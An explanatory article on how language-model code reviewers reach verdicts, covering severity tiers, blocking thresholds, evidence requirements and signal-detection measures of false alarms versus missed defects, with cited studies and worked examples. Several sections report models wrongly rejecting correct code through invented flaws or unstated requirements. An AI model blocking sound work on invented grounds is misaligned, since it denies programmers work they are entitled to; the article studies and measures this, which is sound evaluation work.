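# Severity rubrics and explicit sign-off criteria for language-model reviewers

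## What does a language model decide when it reviews a piece of work?

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now check work as well as produce it. The most common case is code review. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits the change as a "pull request" (called a "merge request" on GitLab, a code-hosting service), and a reviewer reads it before it joins the main version. The reviewer used to be a colleague but is now often a model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in October 2025.

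Language models review technical designs and incident reports as well as code. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, has them read designs before anyone builds from them and incident reports after something has broken. Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, counts almost 600 designs and more than 200 incident reports since May 2026. Most measurements of model review still come from code, because tests can usually settle whether a program works, and there is no equivalent test for a design document.

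Some language-model reviewers can hold up work, so it matters when and why they object. The people who deploy them try to control this with written instructions about what counts as a serious problem and what should stop approval. These instructions might make a model's verdicts more accurate, or they might only change how often it objects, replacing one kind of mistake with another.

### What goes in and what comes out

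OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that want to run a model reviewer on their own machines, describes a typical setup. The model receives a prompt, the name of the repository (the project's store of code), a list of the changed files, and the diff, which shows the lines the change adds and removes, with five unchanged lines around them for context. It can also read the rest of the repository.

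A language-model reviewer returns a list of findings, which may be empty, and a verdict. A **finding** is one objection to the work. In OpenAI's format, each finding has a short title, an explanation, a file and line range, a priority from 0 to 3 and a confidence between 0 and 1. The **verdict** is the reviewer's overall decision to approve the work or withhold approval, which OpenAI's format limits to "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect".

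The guide's prompt instructs the model to prioritise severe issues, but it does not define the four priority numbers or specify which of them make a patch incorrect. The guide's GitLab version drops the priority field but keeps the verdict. In both versions, the model has to supply its own rule for reaching a verdict from its findings.

Experiments often simplify the task further. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses a prompt that shows a model a requirement and a short Python function and asks only for a yes or no on whether the code meets the requirement. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) treats review as a decision to approve or reject, and asks for a label of "Correct" or "Incorrect", feedback, and a repaired version where needed. These designs make verdicts easy to score against tests, but they are further from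 deployed review, where the model can explore the codebase. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and reported fewer false ones.

### Three judgements inside one verdict

A reviewer that withholds approval has judged that an objection is true, that it matters, and that it should stop the work, usually without separating these judgements.

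The simplest of these decisions is whether an objection is true. Before Cloudflare built its current reviewer, its engineers tried giving a model a diff and a rough prompt asking it to find bugs. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the result as a flood of vague suggestions, with reports of syntax errors that did not exist and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. Ranking those objections by importance would not have made them valid.

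An objection can also be true and not worth making. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typing error in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. They want findings that maximise

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* the cost that a true finding saves, *V* the cost of having a person check it, and *F* the damage that a mistaken one does. For the typing error *p* is close to 1, so the last term vanishes. But the finding saves almost nothing and a person still has to read it, so the total falls below zero. Importance depends on the setting as well as on the defect. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* tells teams that they can have documentation typos treated as "P1", one of the two priorities that its reviewer posts on GitHub.

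Whether a true and important objection should stop approval is a matter of policy. For example, each of Cloudflare's written engineering standards contains requirements marked MUST, and the reviewing model flags violations as soon as the company approves the standard. Those findings are only advice until somebody promotes the standard to "enforced". After that, the same violation can hold up a change, even though neither the code nor the harm is different. Reimann reports close to 230,000 flagged violations, and almost 16,000 of them (about 7 percent) caused the model to withhold approval.

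A bare "incorrect" doesn't show which of the reviewer's judgements went wrong. Two of Jin and Chen's prompts also asked for reasons, so they could sort 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting correct functions. In nearly half (48.2 percent), the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that anyone could check. In another 14.1 percent, it faulted the code for breaking a requirement that the task had never stated. Complaints about speed or style were rare. On this evidence, wrongful rejections come mostly from false claims about the code or the task. But the prompts asked only whether the code met a stated requirement, which left little room for complaints about taste, and a reviewer with a broader brief may well make more of them. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), which examined the errors of eight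 models by hand, found some rejections based on matters other than whether the code worked.

Cloudflare's current system separates these judgements. Up to seven specialised model reviewers produce findings, each with a severity label. A coordinating model then drops the false and speculative findings, reassesses the severity of the rest, and applies a written rubric to decide on approval. With a single prompt that asks for problems and a verdict, one model has to do all of this in one pass.

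### The two kinds of error

A **false alarm** is an objection to, or a rejection of, work that does not have the alleged defect. A **missed defect** is a real defect that the reviewer lets pass. Either error can occur in a single finding or in the whole verdict, and a reviewer can be right at one level and wrong at the other. For example, a model may reject a faulty program because of a defect it invented. The verdict is then right by luck, but the finding is a false alarm and the model has missed the real defect. A model may also describe a real defect accurately but judge it minor and approve the work, in which case the finding is correct but the approval counts as a missed defect.

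To count false alarms, an experimenter needs **clean items**, which are test items known to contain no defect of the kind sought. If a reviewer that should check correctness rejects a clean item over a variable name, the verdict is a false alarm, even though the complaint may be fair. Some items labeled clean may still be defective, because "known" usually means that the code passes its tests. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge* reports a few incorrect programs that passed their tests, so the model's correct rejections were counted as errors.

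Jin and Chen, Cihan and colleagues, and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge* all make correct code the positive class, although most people would expect "positive" to mean that the reviewer found something, as in a medical test. Their "false negative" is therefore a rejection of correct code, called a false alarm here, and their "false positive" is a missed defect. Jin and Chen report a false-negative rate of 26.2 percent for GPT-4o on one set of programming tasks with the yes-or-no prompt, which means that the model rejected about a quarter of the correct programs. Its false-positive rate of 2.44 percent means that it accepted about one faulty program in forty.

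Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or missed defects are worse. Cihan and colleagues prefer false alarms, because wrongly rejecting a change mainly inconveniences its author, while merging a faulty one can cause trouble for everybody. Trębacz and colleagues accept some missed defects in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a noisy reviewer, which then protects nothing. A reviewer can easily reduce false alarms by objecting less, or missed defects by objecting more, so it helps to distinguish *discrimination*, how well it separates defective from sound work, from *response bias*, how readily it objects.

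### Four instructions

**Severity tiers** are labels for how much harm a reported problem would do if it were real. Telling a reviewer to use them affects how it judges a problem's importance. Because the labels assume the problem is real, an imaginary security hole can get the highest label as easily as an actual one.

A **blocking threshold** is the rule for which findings are enough to withhold approval and stop the work. In its documentation, the code-hosting service GitHub describes a gate set at "Warning and above", which blocks a merge for errors and warnings but not for notes. On the same page, GitHub asks the programmer to decide whether each finding really applies, which the gate cannot do.

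A **null report** is a review that states no problem was found. A prompt that asks for problems may lead a model to invent some. Allowing null reports makes an empty list an acceptable answer, so it indirectly affects the model's judgement of whether a problem is real.

An **evidence requirement** is a rule that an objection counts only with stated support, such as a cited line, a counterexample or a failing test. It directly addresses whether the objection is true, though the amount of support required varies widely. OpenAI's guide warns the model that comments with wrong line numbers will be rejected, but a correct line number only shows where an objection points. A failing test is stronger support because it shows that something breaks.

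Some of the instructions can sit outside the prompt. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a reviewer built on Claude, shows teams how to redefine severity, how to require a file and line for claims about what code does, and how to have a review open with "No blocking issues" when it finds only minor points. If the reviewer finds nothing, it reports that. The product never blocks a merge. A team that wants to block merges at some threshold has to write a script that reads how many findings the model labeled at each severity and applies the team's rule.

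### A worked example

Suppose that a shop's website needs a function for the average of a product's ratings, and that it must return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when a product has no ratings yet. A programmer submits this:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    t = 0
    for r in ratings:
        t = t + r
    return t / len(ratings)
```

An imaginary reviewer raises three findings.

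- **Empty list.** A product without ratings makes the function divide by zero and crash. This is true, and it breaks the requirement.
- **Name.** The variable `t` should be called `total`. This is a fair point of style, and the program runs the same either way.
- **Fraction.** Dividing whole numbers discards the fraction, so ratings of 4 and 5 would average 4. This is false. Python 2 behaved that way, but the current Python 3 returns 4.5.

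The programmer then repairs the empty-list fault, changing only the top of the function, where he or she adds a check. The repaired version is a clean item as far as correctness goes. The table shows which findings block approval as the instructions are added one at a time. It assumes that the reviewer follows each instruction and, on its second reading, repeats any of its objections that still seem to apply.

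| Instructions in force | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Withheld: empty list, name, fraction | Withheld: name, fraction |
| Severity tiers | Withheld: empty list (high), fraction (high), name (low) | Withheld: fraction (high), name (low) |
| + blocking threshold: only "high" blocks | Withheld: empty list, fraction | Withheld: fraction |
| + permission for a null report | Withheld: empty list, fraction | Withheld: fraction |
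| + evidence requirement: an input that fails when run | Withheld: empty list | Approved |

The reviewer correctly rejects the original version under every set of instructions. Scoring only that version would suggest that the instructions have no effect, even though they reduce the grounds for refusal from three to the one that is real. The effect on the verdict shows up in the repaired version. Severity tiers alone change the labels but not the decision, because no rule connects the two. The threshold stops the complaint about the name from blocking approval, but not the complaint about the imagined loss of the fraction, because that loss would be a serious fault if it were real.

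Permission to report nothing has no effect here because, in this example, the reviewer is wrong about how Python's division works, and the permission doesn't correct that. If the reviewer had made the claim only because the prompt asked for problems, the permission might have removed it, and the repaired version would then have passed one row earlier. The evidence requirement removes the claim in either case, because running the function on 4 and 5 gives 4.5 and the reviewer has no failing input to show.

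Small changes to the story lead to missed defects instead. If the reviewer labels the empty-list finding "low" because few products lack ratings, the original version passes the threshold even though the comments accurately describe its real fault. The evidence requirement can also let defects through. An empty list is easy to test, but some faults appear only when two processes run in a particular order, and Cloudflare lists these among the bugs its reviewers struggle to catch from a diff. A reviewer might correctly suspect such a fault but have no failing run to show, in which case its objection would not count under the last row of the table.

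## How can a better reviewer be told apart from a stricter one?

If a reviewer catches more defects after a team rewrites its prompt, it may have become better at telling defects from acceptable work, or it may be objecting to more of everything. The number of defects caught rises in both cases, so it cannot show which change occurred.

Psychologists had the same problem in studies of perception, because a listener who always says "yes, I heard it" never misses a faint tone. They handle it with signal detection theory, set out in an influential book by Green and Swets (1966), which measures how well people detect a signal separately from how willing they are to report one. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas and describes uses well outside perception. For example, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes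 on, usually because they have become more reluctant to call an item faulty. Reducing that reluctance would not help if the cause were failing eyesight. A study of juries is closer to the case of written sign-off criteria. It found that different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

### Two rates and two measures

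For a reviewer, the signal is a defect and the response is an objection. The simplest objection to start with is a refusal to approve the item. The **hit rate**, *H*, is then the share of defective items that the reviewer rejects, and the **false-alarm rate**, *FA*, is the share of clean items that it rejects.

In the theory, each item arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, which objects whenever that amount passes a cut-off. Defective items arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts vary, so some sound items arouse more than some defective ones. Plotted, the amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound items and one for defective items. Discrimination, *d'*, is the distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve). Response bias, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between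 the centres.

Nobody can observe the suspicion itself, but the two rates are enough to work out both measures. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: *z*(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the curve to its left, in standard deviations from the centre. So *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.05) is −1.64 and *z*(0.95) is 1.64. If 5 percent of sound changes draw an objection, the cut-off must lie 1.64 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for sound work. In the same way, *z*(*H*) gives the distance from the cut-off up to the centre of the curve for defective work. Adding the two distances gives *d'*, and measuring the cut-off from the midpoint gives *c*:

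$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

A *d'* of 0 means the reviewer rejects sound and defective work equally often. When *c* is 0, the reviewer misses defects at the same rate as it raises false alarms. A reviewer with a positive *c* is slow to object, and one with a negative *c* is quick to object. Psychologists call a negative *c* "liberal" because the observer says yes freely. Here, yes means reporting a defect, so a programmer would call the same reviewer strict.

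In Jin and Chen's test, GPT-4o rejected 97.56 percent of the faulty programs and 26.2 percent of the correct ones. The formulas give a *d'* of about 2.6 and a *c* of about −0.67, so the model distinguished faulty programs from correct ones fairly well but also leaned toward rejecting programs.

Applying signal detection theory to a language model doesn't require the model to contain anything like an internal measure of suspicion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) applies the theory to three models to break their performance into components, and explicitly not to explain how they work inside.

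### A thousand changes

In a hypothetical example, three reviewers judge the same 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective. Two of them have the same discrimination, *d'* = 2, but the lenient one rejects 5 percent of sound changes and the strict one rejects 30 percent. The third has a *d'* of 3 and rejects 5 percent of sound changes.

| Reviewer | *d'* | *c* | Defects caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Correct verdicts | Precision |
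|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 0.64 | 64 | 45 | 92% | 59% |
| Strict | 2 | −0.48 | 93 | 270 | 72% | 26% |
| Better | 3 | 0.14 | 91 | 45 | 95% | 67% |

For the lenient reviewer, *z*(*FA*) is −1.64, so *z*(*H*) must be 2 − 1.64 = 0.36, a hit rate of 64 percent. The other rows follow in the same way.

The strict reviewer catches 29 more defects than the lenient one but raises 225 more false alarms, nearly eight for each extra defect. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed defect is compared with a false alarm. The better reviewer catches 27 more defects than the lenient one without raising any more false alarms.

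If *d'* stays at 2 and the cut-off slides from one end to the other, each position gives a pair of rates, and the pairs trace a curve known as the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC:

$$H = \Phi\,[z(FA) + d']$$

Here Φ reverses *z*, turning a position back into a proportion. At *d'* = 2, the curve gives a hit rate of 37 percent at 1 percent false alarms, 84 percent at 16 percent, and 98 percent at 50 percent. The lenient and strict reviewers sit at different points on this curve. The better reviewer sits on a higher curve, with a hit rate of 75 percent at 1 percent false alarms. An instruction that only makes a reviewer more or less willing to object moves it along its curve. The reviewer has to move to a higher curve to catch more defects without raising more false alarms.

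The share of correct verdicts mixes the two things up. The strict reviewer gets 72 percent right against the lenient one's 92 percent, although both discriminate equally well. (A program that approved everything would get 90 percent right.)

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found this pattern in real models, though with restaurant recommendations rather than code. Five language models checked whether an assistant's recommendation met a customer's requirements. Some recommendations contained a planted error, and most came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its choice. When the evidence did not identify the restaurant it described, the models' accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent as these accounts grew more detailed. Accuracy fell because false alarms rose from 39 to 60 percent, while the models still caught practically every error. Over the same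 range, *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while *d'* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

The formulas don't work for a reviewer that catches everything, because *z* is infinite at rates of 0 and 1. Stanislaw and Todorov describe two common remedies. The first adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to each of the two totals, before calculating the rates, so 20 defects caught out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6 percent. The second changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/*n* and 1 with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of items of that kind. They report that the second method is more common but gives biased estimates of *d'*, and that the first may be more satisfactory.

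The correction can change *d'* substantially. With the two most detailed accounts, Chen and colleagues' models missed nothing in about 285 trials each, so the reported *d'* of about 2.7 depends on the half-hit adjustment. No misses in ten times as many trials would have given about 3.3. The result therefore rules out a collapse in discrimination but not an improvement. The rise in false alarms does not depend on the correction.

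### Precision and rare defects

Studies of code review more often report precision and recall. Recall is another name for the hit rate, the share of defects the reviewer catches. Precision is the share of its objections that are correct. The lenient reviewer raises 64 correct objections and 45 false ones, so its precision is 64 out of 109, or 59 percent.

Precision depends on how common defects are, and *H* and *FA* need not. If π is the share of changes that are defective, then

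$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)\,FA}$$

Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 changes are defective. The lenient reviewer, with the same *d'* and the same *c*, now catches about 6 defects and raises about 50 false alarms, so its precision drops to 11 percent. If 500 were defective, it would catch 319 and raise 25 false alarms, for a precision of 93 percent. False alarms come from changes without defects, so when defects are rare, the reviewer raises more false alarms and catches fewer defects.

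A team can therefore see its reviewer's precision fall because its programmers have become more careful. For the same reason, precision measured on a test set where half the items are defective is a poor guide to precision in a repository where one change in fifty is defective. *H* and *FA* carry over better, as long as the defects in the repository are about as hard to spot as those in the test.

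### Why a test needs clean items

If the test contained only the 100 defective changes, the strict reviewer would score 93, the better one 91, and a program that rejected everything 100. Calculating *d'* and *c* requires *FA*, which can only be measured on clean items.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers only on defective changes, so it doesn't measure how often they would object to a sound one. The researchers took real bugs from open-source Python projects and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. The pull request in each of the 174 test items contains one known defect, and the main score is the share of these defects that a reviewer finds. The best systems found about a third. A second score, the share of comments that are useful, measures how much noise a programmer would have to read on a defective change, which gives some protection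 against reviewers that comment on everything. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, did well on this second score, with 78.0 percent of its comments useful, but found only 8.1 percent of the known defects.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *SWR-Bench* from 500 pull requests that needed changes and 500 clean ones. To select them, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the history of past pull requests three times and list every change the human reviewers had asked for, then kept only the pull requests on which the three readings agreed. They discarded those with faults that only later changes had fixed, and matched the clean ones to the rest on features such as size, so that a reviewer could not tell them apart by length. Two people checked each candidate for the final set.

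Any comment on a clean pull request counts as a false alarm in this set. This rule is harsh because a sensible suggestion that the original reviewers never made counts against the tool as much as an invented bug. It probably explains some of the low precision that Zeng and colleagues report. In their best result, from PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about one finding in six matched a known problem. A shortage of pull requests with problems can't be the main reason, since half of them needed changes.

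### Correcting an approval rate

*H* and *FA* also help a team estimate what share of a batch of work is sound. The reviewer's approval rate is an unreliable estimate of that share because it depends on the reviewer's cut-off. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 changes are sound, so the true share is 90 percent. The lenient reviewer approves 855 sound changes and 36 defective ones, or 89.1 percent of the batch. The strict reviewer, which differs only in its cut-off, approves 630 sound changes and 7 defective ones, or 63.7 percent.

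Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such rates with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Approvals have two sources, sound work that the reviewer passes and defective work that it misses. If θ is the share of work that is really sound, the approval rate *p* should be

$$p = \theta\,(1 - FA) + (1-\theta)(1-H)$$

and solving for θ gives

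$$\theta = \frac{p + H - 1}{H - FA}$$

For the lenient reviewer this is (0.891 + 0.64 − 1) / (0.64 − 0.05) = 0.90, and for the strict one it is (0.637 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.93 − 0.30) = 0.90, so both now give the right answer.

Lee and colleagues show that the raw approval rate overestimates the share of sound work when little of the work is sound, because missed defects inflate the rate, and underestimates it when most of the work is sound, because false alarms then outnumber missed defects. If half the changes were defective, the lenient reviewer would approve 65.5 percent of the batch.

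A team has to estimate *H* and *FA* from a sample that people have also judged, and errors in those estimates carry through to the result. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that recognises 70 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of right ones, with a raw approval rate of 30 percent. Getting the confidence interval below 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-labeled examples, even with unlimited unlabeled ones. The interval widens quickly as *H* and *FA* approach each other, because the correction divides by their difference. The labeled sample can contain a different share of sound work from the batch, but the reviewer must make errors at the same rates on both. The correction applies only to the total and does not show which approvals were wrong.

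### Where real reviews don't fit the theory

So far each item has received one yes-or-no answer, but a real review may contain several findings or none. A false-alarm rate for findings would need a count of all the objections the reviewer could have made but didn't, and no such count exists. Radiologists have the same problem when a scan may show several tumours. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* describes a variant called free-response ROC, which plots the share of nodules found against the average number of false marks per scan. Patients with many nodules count for more here, so the study uses a weighted alternative that counts every patient equally.

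In Zeng and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1, PR-Review found 25.5 percent of the known problems and produced 1.4 false findings per pull request. Hybrid-Review, which adds reports from automatic code-analysis tools to the prompt, found 28.4 percent, about three points more, but produced 7.6 false findings per pull request, more than five times as many.

A reviewer that rarely raises a false objection on any single point can still reject a large share of sound changes if it checks many points in each one. Suppose it checks ten points, has a 5 percent chance of raising a false objection on each, and any objection blocks approval. It will then reject about 40 percent of sound changes, assuming the errors are independent.

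Another difficulty is that real changes contain unlabeled defects. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge this and count other correct reports as valid suggestions, separate from the known defect. In a test with supposedly clean items, unlabeled defects lower the measured scores of good reviewers more. Suppose that 45 of the 900 sound changes in the example really contain an unnoticed defect. The better reviewer rejects about 41 of these and 43 of the truly sound ones, so nearly half of its apparent false alarms are correct. Its measured *d'* falls from 3 to about 2.7, while the lenient reviewer's falls from 2 to about 1.8, so the test understates the difference between them.

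Scoring a reviewer involves deciding whether its comments describe particular bugs. This takes judgement, and researchers often leave it to another model. Pereira and colleagues had three models score the same comments. The three agreed on which systems did better but not on how well each did, so hit rates from different judges are not comparable. On 60 reviews that three developers also labeled, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of developers 71.7 percent of the time, and the developers did not agree very closely with each other either. Zeng and colleagues got better agreement when they asked only whether a review covered a listed problem. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of human and model judges scored between about 0.71 and 0.87. A narrow question with a written answer to check against seems easier to score reliably, although the two studies differ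 in other ways too.

The formula for *d'* assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are, plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*FA*) for different cut-offs gives a straight line with a slope of 1. Cacioli measured slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 in three small models that answered trivia questions. Those models were not reviewing anything, so reviewers may have different slopes, but the effect could be large. With a slope of 0.6, a reviewer that catches 64 percent of defects at 5 percent false alarms would catch about 85 percent at 30 percent false alarms, rather than the 93 percent expected with a slope of 1. Its calculated *d'* would fall from 2 to about 1.55 even though only the cut-off had moved, and an experimenter might conclude that a stricter prompt had made the reviewer worse.

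An experimenter cannot tell from one pair of rates whether this is happening. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend asking for graded answers, which a reviewer already gives if it attaches a confidence to each verdict. The experimenter can count only the objections made with confidence above 0.9, then those above 0.7, and so on, and each threshold adds a point to the curve.

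## What do severity tiers change in the decision to block?

Deployed reviewers use severity labels to sort comments, to choose which ones to show programmers, and sometimes to block a change. Their makers define the tiers differently enough that the same fault could block a change under one scale and pass under another.

### What the top tier means

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ranks its findings from P0 down to P3. OpenAI's own guide doesn't define these levels, but a Codex guide hosted on Mintlify, a documentation platform, does. It is unclear whether OpenAI wrote that guide. P0 is defined there as a universal problem that blocks a release, operations or major usage, and that a team should drop everything to fix. P1 is urgent and belongs in the next cycle of work, P2 can wait, and P3 is nice to have. The verdict is "patch is incorrect" if the model finds at least one blocking issue, which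 the guide says is usually a P0 or P1.

That rule fits awkwardly with the definition of P1, because a fault that can wait for the next cycle doesn't obviously need to block the current merge. In the guide's example, the model rejects a patch over a P1 finding, a database query that would let attackers run their own commands. A missing error check that could crash the application is rated only P2. By that standard, the empty-list crash in `average_rating` might also be a P2, and the faulty version could pass.

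Anthropic's reviewer uses two tiers for faults in the change and a separate label, Pre-existing, for bugs that were already there. Google's *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub* lists four tiers. Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, has a prompt for reviewing code with Gemini from the command line, and the prompt's definitions are much more detailed.

| Scale | Top tier | Bottom tier | Effect of a top-tier finding |
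|---|---|---|---|
| Codex guide on Mintlify | P0: blocks a release, operations or major usage | P3: nice to have | Verdict of "patch is incorrect" |
| Anthropic | Important: a bug to fix before merging | Nit: minor and not blocking | A comment; the merge stays open |
| Flutter | Critical: will cause a production failure, security breach or similar disaster | Low: minor or stylistic | A comment; the model may not reject the change |
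| Google | Critical: no definition given | Low: no definition given | A comment |

Anthropic defines its top tier by what should happen to the merge, so a model that labels a finding Important is also deciding that it should block. A script that blocks on Important findings enforces that decision. Flutter defines its top tier by harm, which leaves a team more room to choose its own threshold, although the prompt adds that Critical issues must be fixed before merging.

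The scales also differ in how they rank breaches of a project's own rules. Anthropic treats a breach of a project's general instructions as a Nit unless the team says otherwise. Google's reviewer typically ranks a breach of the team's style guide high enough to post. Flutter's prompt assigns some tiers by category, so typos are always Low and comments on test files never rise above Medium. Assigning tiers by category should make labels more consistent, but it can also understate harm. For example, a test that passes whatever the code does could let a serious fault through, but the prompt would still cap a comment on that test at Medium.

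### From labels to a verdict

Many teams use severity to decide which comments to display. Gemini Code Assist posts comments of Medium severity and above by default. Google's programming language Dart keeps that setting for its code, while Google's build tool Bazel raises the threshold to Critical. If the reviewer labels a real defect High, a programmer working on Bazel won't see the comment and can't correct the label. Qodo's *Configure severity thresholds* describes a gentler arrangement that moves findings below the threshold from the code to the review's summary. GitHub (2026) added High, Medium and Low labels to comments from its Copilot reviewer so that programmers can decide what to address first.

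In these examples, the model's severity ratings and verdicts do not themselves block a change. Flutter's prompt forbids the model from approving or requesting changes, even after a Critical finding, and OpenAI's example scripts post the verdict as an ordinary comment. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) leaves hard enforcement to tests, branch protections and required approvals.

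A team that wants severity to block changes has to add a rule. CommitBrief's *Severity and CI gating* documents a common one. With its threshold set at High, the check fails if any finding is High or Critical. If the severities of the findings are numbers *s*, with larger numbers for worse faults, and *k* is the threshold, the change stops when

$$\max(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n) \ge k$$

The decision to block depends only on the most severe finding. A single High finding blocks a change that twenty Medium findings would not. An extra finding can turn an approval into a rejection but never the reverse, because nothing a reviewer reports counts in the change's favour.

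OpenAI's format lets the model decide how severity labels determine the verdict, so the model could report a P0 fault and still answer "patch is correct", or report nothing and answer "patch is incorrect". A team can avoid these contradictions by using a script to compute the verdict from the labels.

### How errors add up

Small risks of a false block add up over findings just as they do over the points a reviewer checks. Ten unfounded findings on a sound change, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a blocking label, again stop it about 40 percent of the time. For *n* findings that each have a chance *q* of a blocking label, the chance of a block is

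$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

| Chance of a blocking label, per finding | 1 finding | 5 findings | 10 findings | 20 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If blocking labels were independent, the reviewer would need to reduce the chance of one to about 0.5 percent per finding to block only 5 percent of sound changes with ten unfounded findings each. Real labels are unlikely to be fully independent, since one misreading of the code can produce several findings. At a 5 percent chance per finding, the reviewer would block 5 percent of these changes if the ten blocking labels always appeared together and 50 percent if no two ever did. Any other pattern would give a rate between these limits.

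The number of findings could greatly affect how often a reviewer blocks sound changes. Zeng and colleagues ran two reviewers on DeepSeek-R1: PR-Review averaged 1.4 false findings per pull request, and Hybrid-Review averaged 7.6. If those averages held for sound changes, each false finding had a 5 percent chance of a blocking label, and findings occurred independently, PR-Review would block about 7 percent of sound changes and Hybrid-Review about 32 percent.

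Unfounded findings can also make a reviewer look better at catching defects, because they block some defective changes for invented reasons. If a reviewer spots the real defect in 60 percent of defective changes and gives it a blocking label in 80 percent of those cases, it blocks 48 percent of defective changes for the right reason. If it also raises two unfounded findings per change, each with a 5 percent chance of blocking, it blocks 53 percent of defective changes and 10 percent of sound ones, a *d'* of about 1.4. With ten unfounded findings per change, it blocks 69 percent of defective changes and 40 percent of sound ones, and *d'* falls to about 0.7.

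A severity threshold raises the share of blocking findings that are real only if real defects tend to get higher labels than invented ones. Suppose a reviewer reports ten real defects and ten invented ones. If eight of each get blocking labels, half the blocking findings are still false. If eight real defects and three invented ones get blocking labels, 73 percent of the blocking findings are correct. The tier definitions don't make the second outcome likely, because an invented defect can sound as harmful as a real one. For example, many of the false claims about program logic in Jin and Chen's study would probably count as Important under Anthropic's definitions.

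Mistaken severity labels can block work even when every finding is true. For example, if a rule blocks at High and a change has ten real faults, all Medium, a reviewer that labels each one a tier too high 10 percent of the time, independently, will block the change 65 percent of the time. If the reviewer labels High faults a tier too low equally often, a change with a single High fault will get through 10 percent of the time. So a reviewer that is equally likely to overrate and underrate severity can still block too much, because one overrated finding is enough to block a change.

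### Can the labels be trusted?

A team could check the labels directly by having several people grade the same findings without seeing the model's labels, then comparing the model's agreement with them to their agreement with each other. Disagreements affect a blocking rule only when they cross its threshold. If only High blocks, two reviewers who differ over Low and Medium still reach the same verdict.

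Published results often measure whether a reviewer finds a problem, which is little evidence of how well it grades one. Srikanth tested whether each Codex finding identified the right priority, among other things. With a repository's own rules in the prompt, Codex reported 98 percent of the required violations, compared with 58.3 percent in the baseline, but he gives no figure for the priorities. Anthropic collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to its reviewer's comments, but these don't measure the accuracy of the labels either, because a thumbs-down can mean that the comment was wrong or that it was noise.

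*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) is the largest study of how a reviewer's labels vary in practice. The researchers identified 248,641 public pull requests that one AI coding product had written and the same or another product had reviewed. People may have reviewed some of them too. To see whether a reviewer behaves differently with different authors, the researchers examined a smaller set of 35,248 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, on changes by five coding agents. CodeRabbit puts a category at the start of most comments, such as "potential issue" for a suspected bug, "refactor suggestion" for working code with room for improvement, or "nitpick" for minor style.

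| Agent that wrote the change | Potential issue | Refactor | Nitpick | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 49.0% | 10.5% | 12.9% | 4,260 |
| Devin | 43.9% | 9.7% | 11.6% | 855 |
| Claude Code | 42.0% | 35.0% | 7.8% | 8,757 |
| Cursor | 34.9% | 33.5% | 19.8% | 5,084 |
| OpenAI Codex | 29.9% | 29.2% | 20.5% | 16,292 |

The remaining comments are mostly diagnostic output, replies, or uncategorized comments. When the total excludes these but includes a rare fourth category, requests to verify something, suspected bugs make up about 68 percent of CodeRabbit's comments on Copilot's code and 37 percent of those on Codex's. Across all comments, the link between author and category is statistically clear but weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.15 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

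The categories are not severity tiers, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb decline to rank them. A refactor suggestion might matter more than a suspected bug in code that nobody uses. Nobody checked whether the comments were correct, and the changes differed in size, programming language and project. The 24.5-point gap in refactor suggestions between Claude Code and Copilot has a reported 95 percent confidence interval of 23.1 to 25.9 points, but the calculation treats each comment as independent. Comments on the same pull request probably resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is likely larger.

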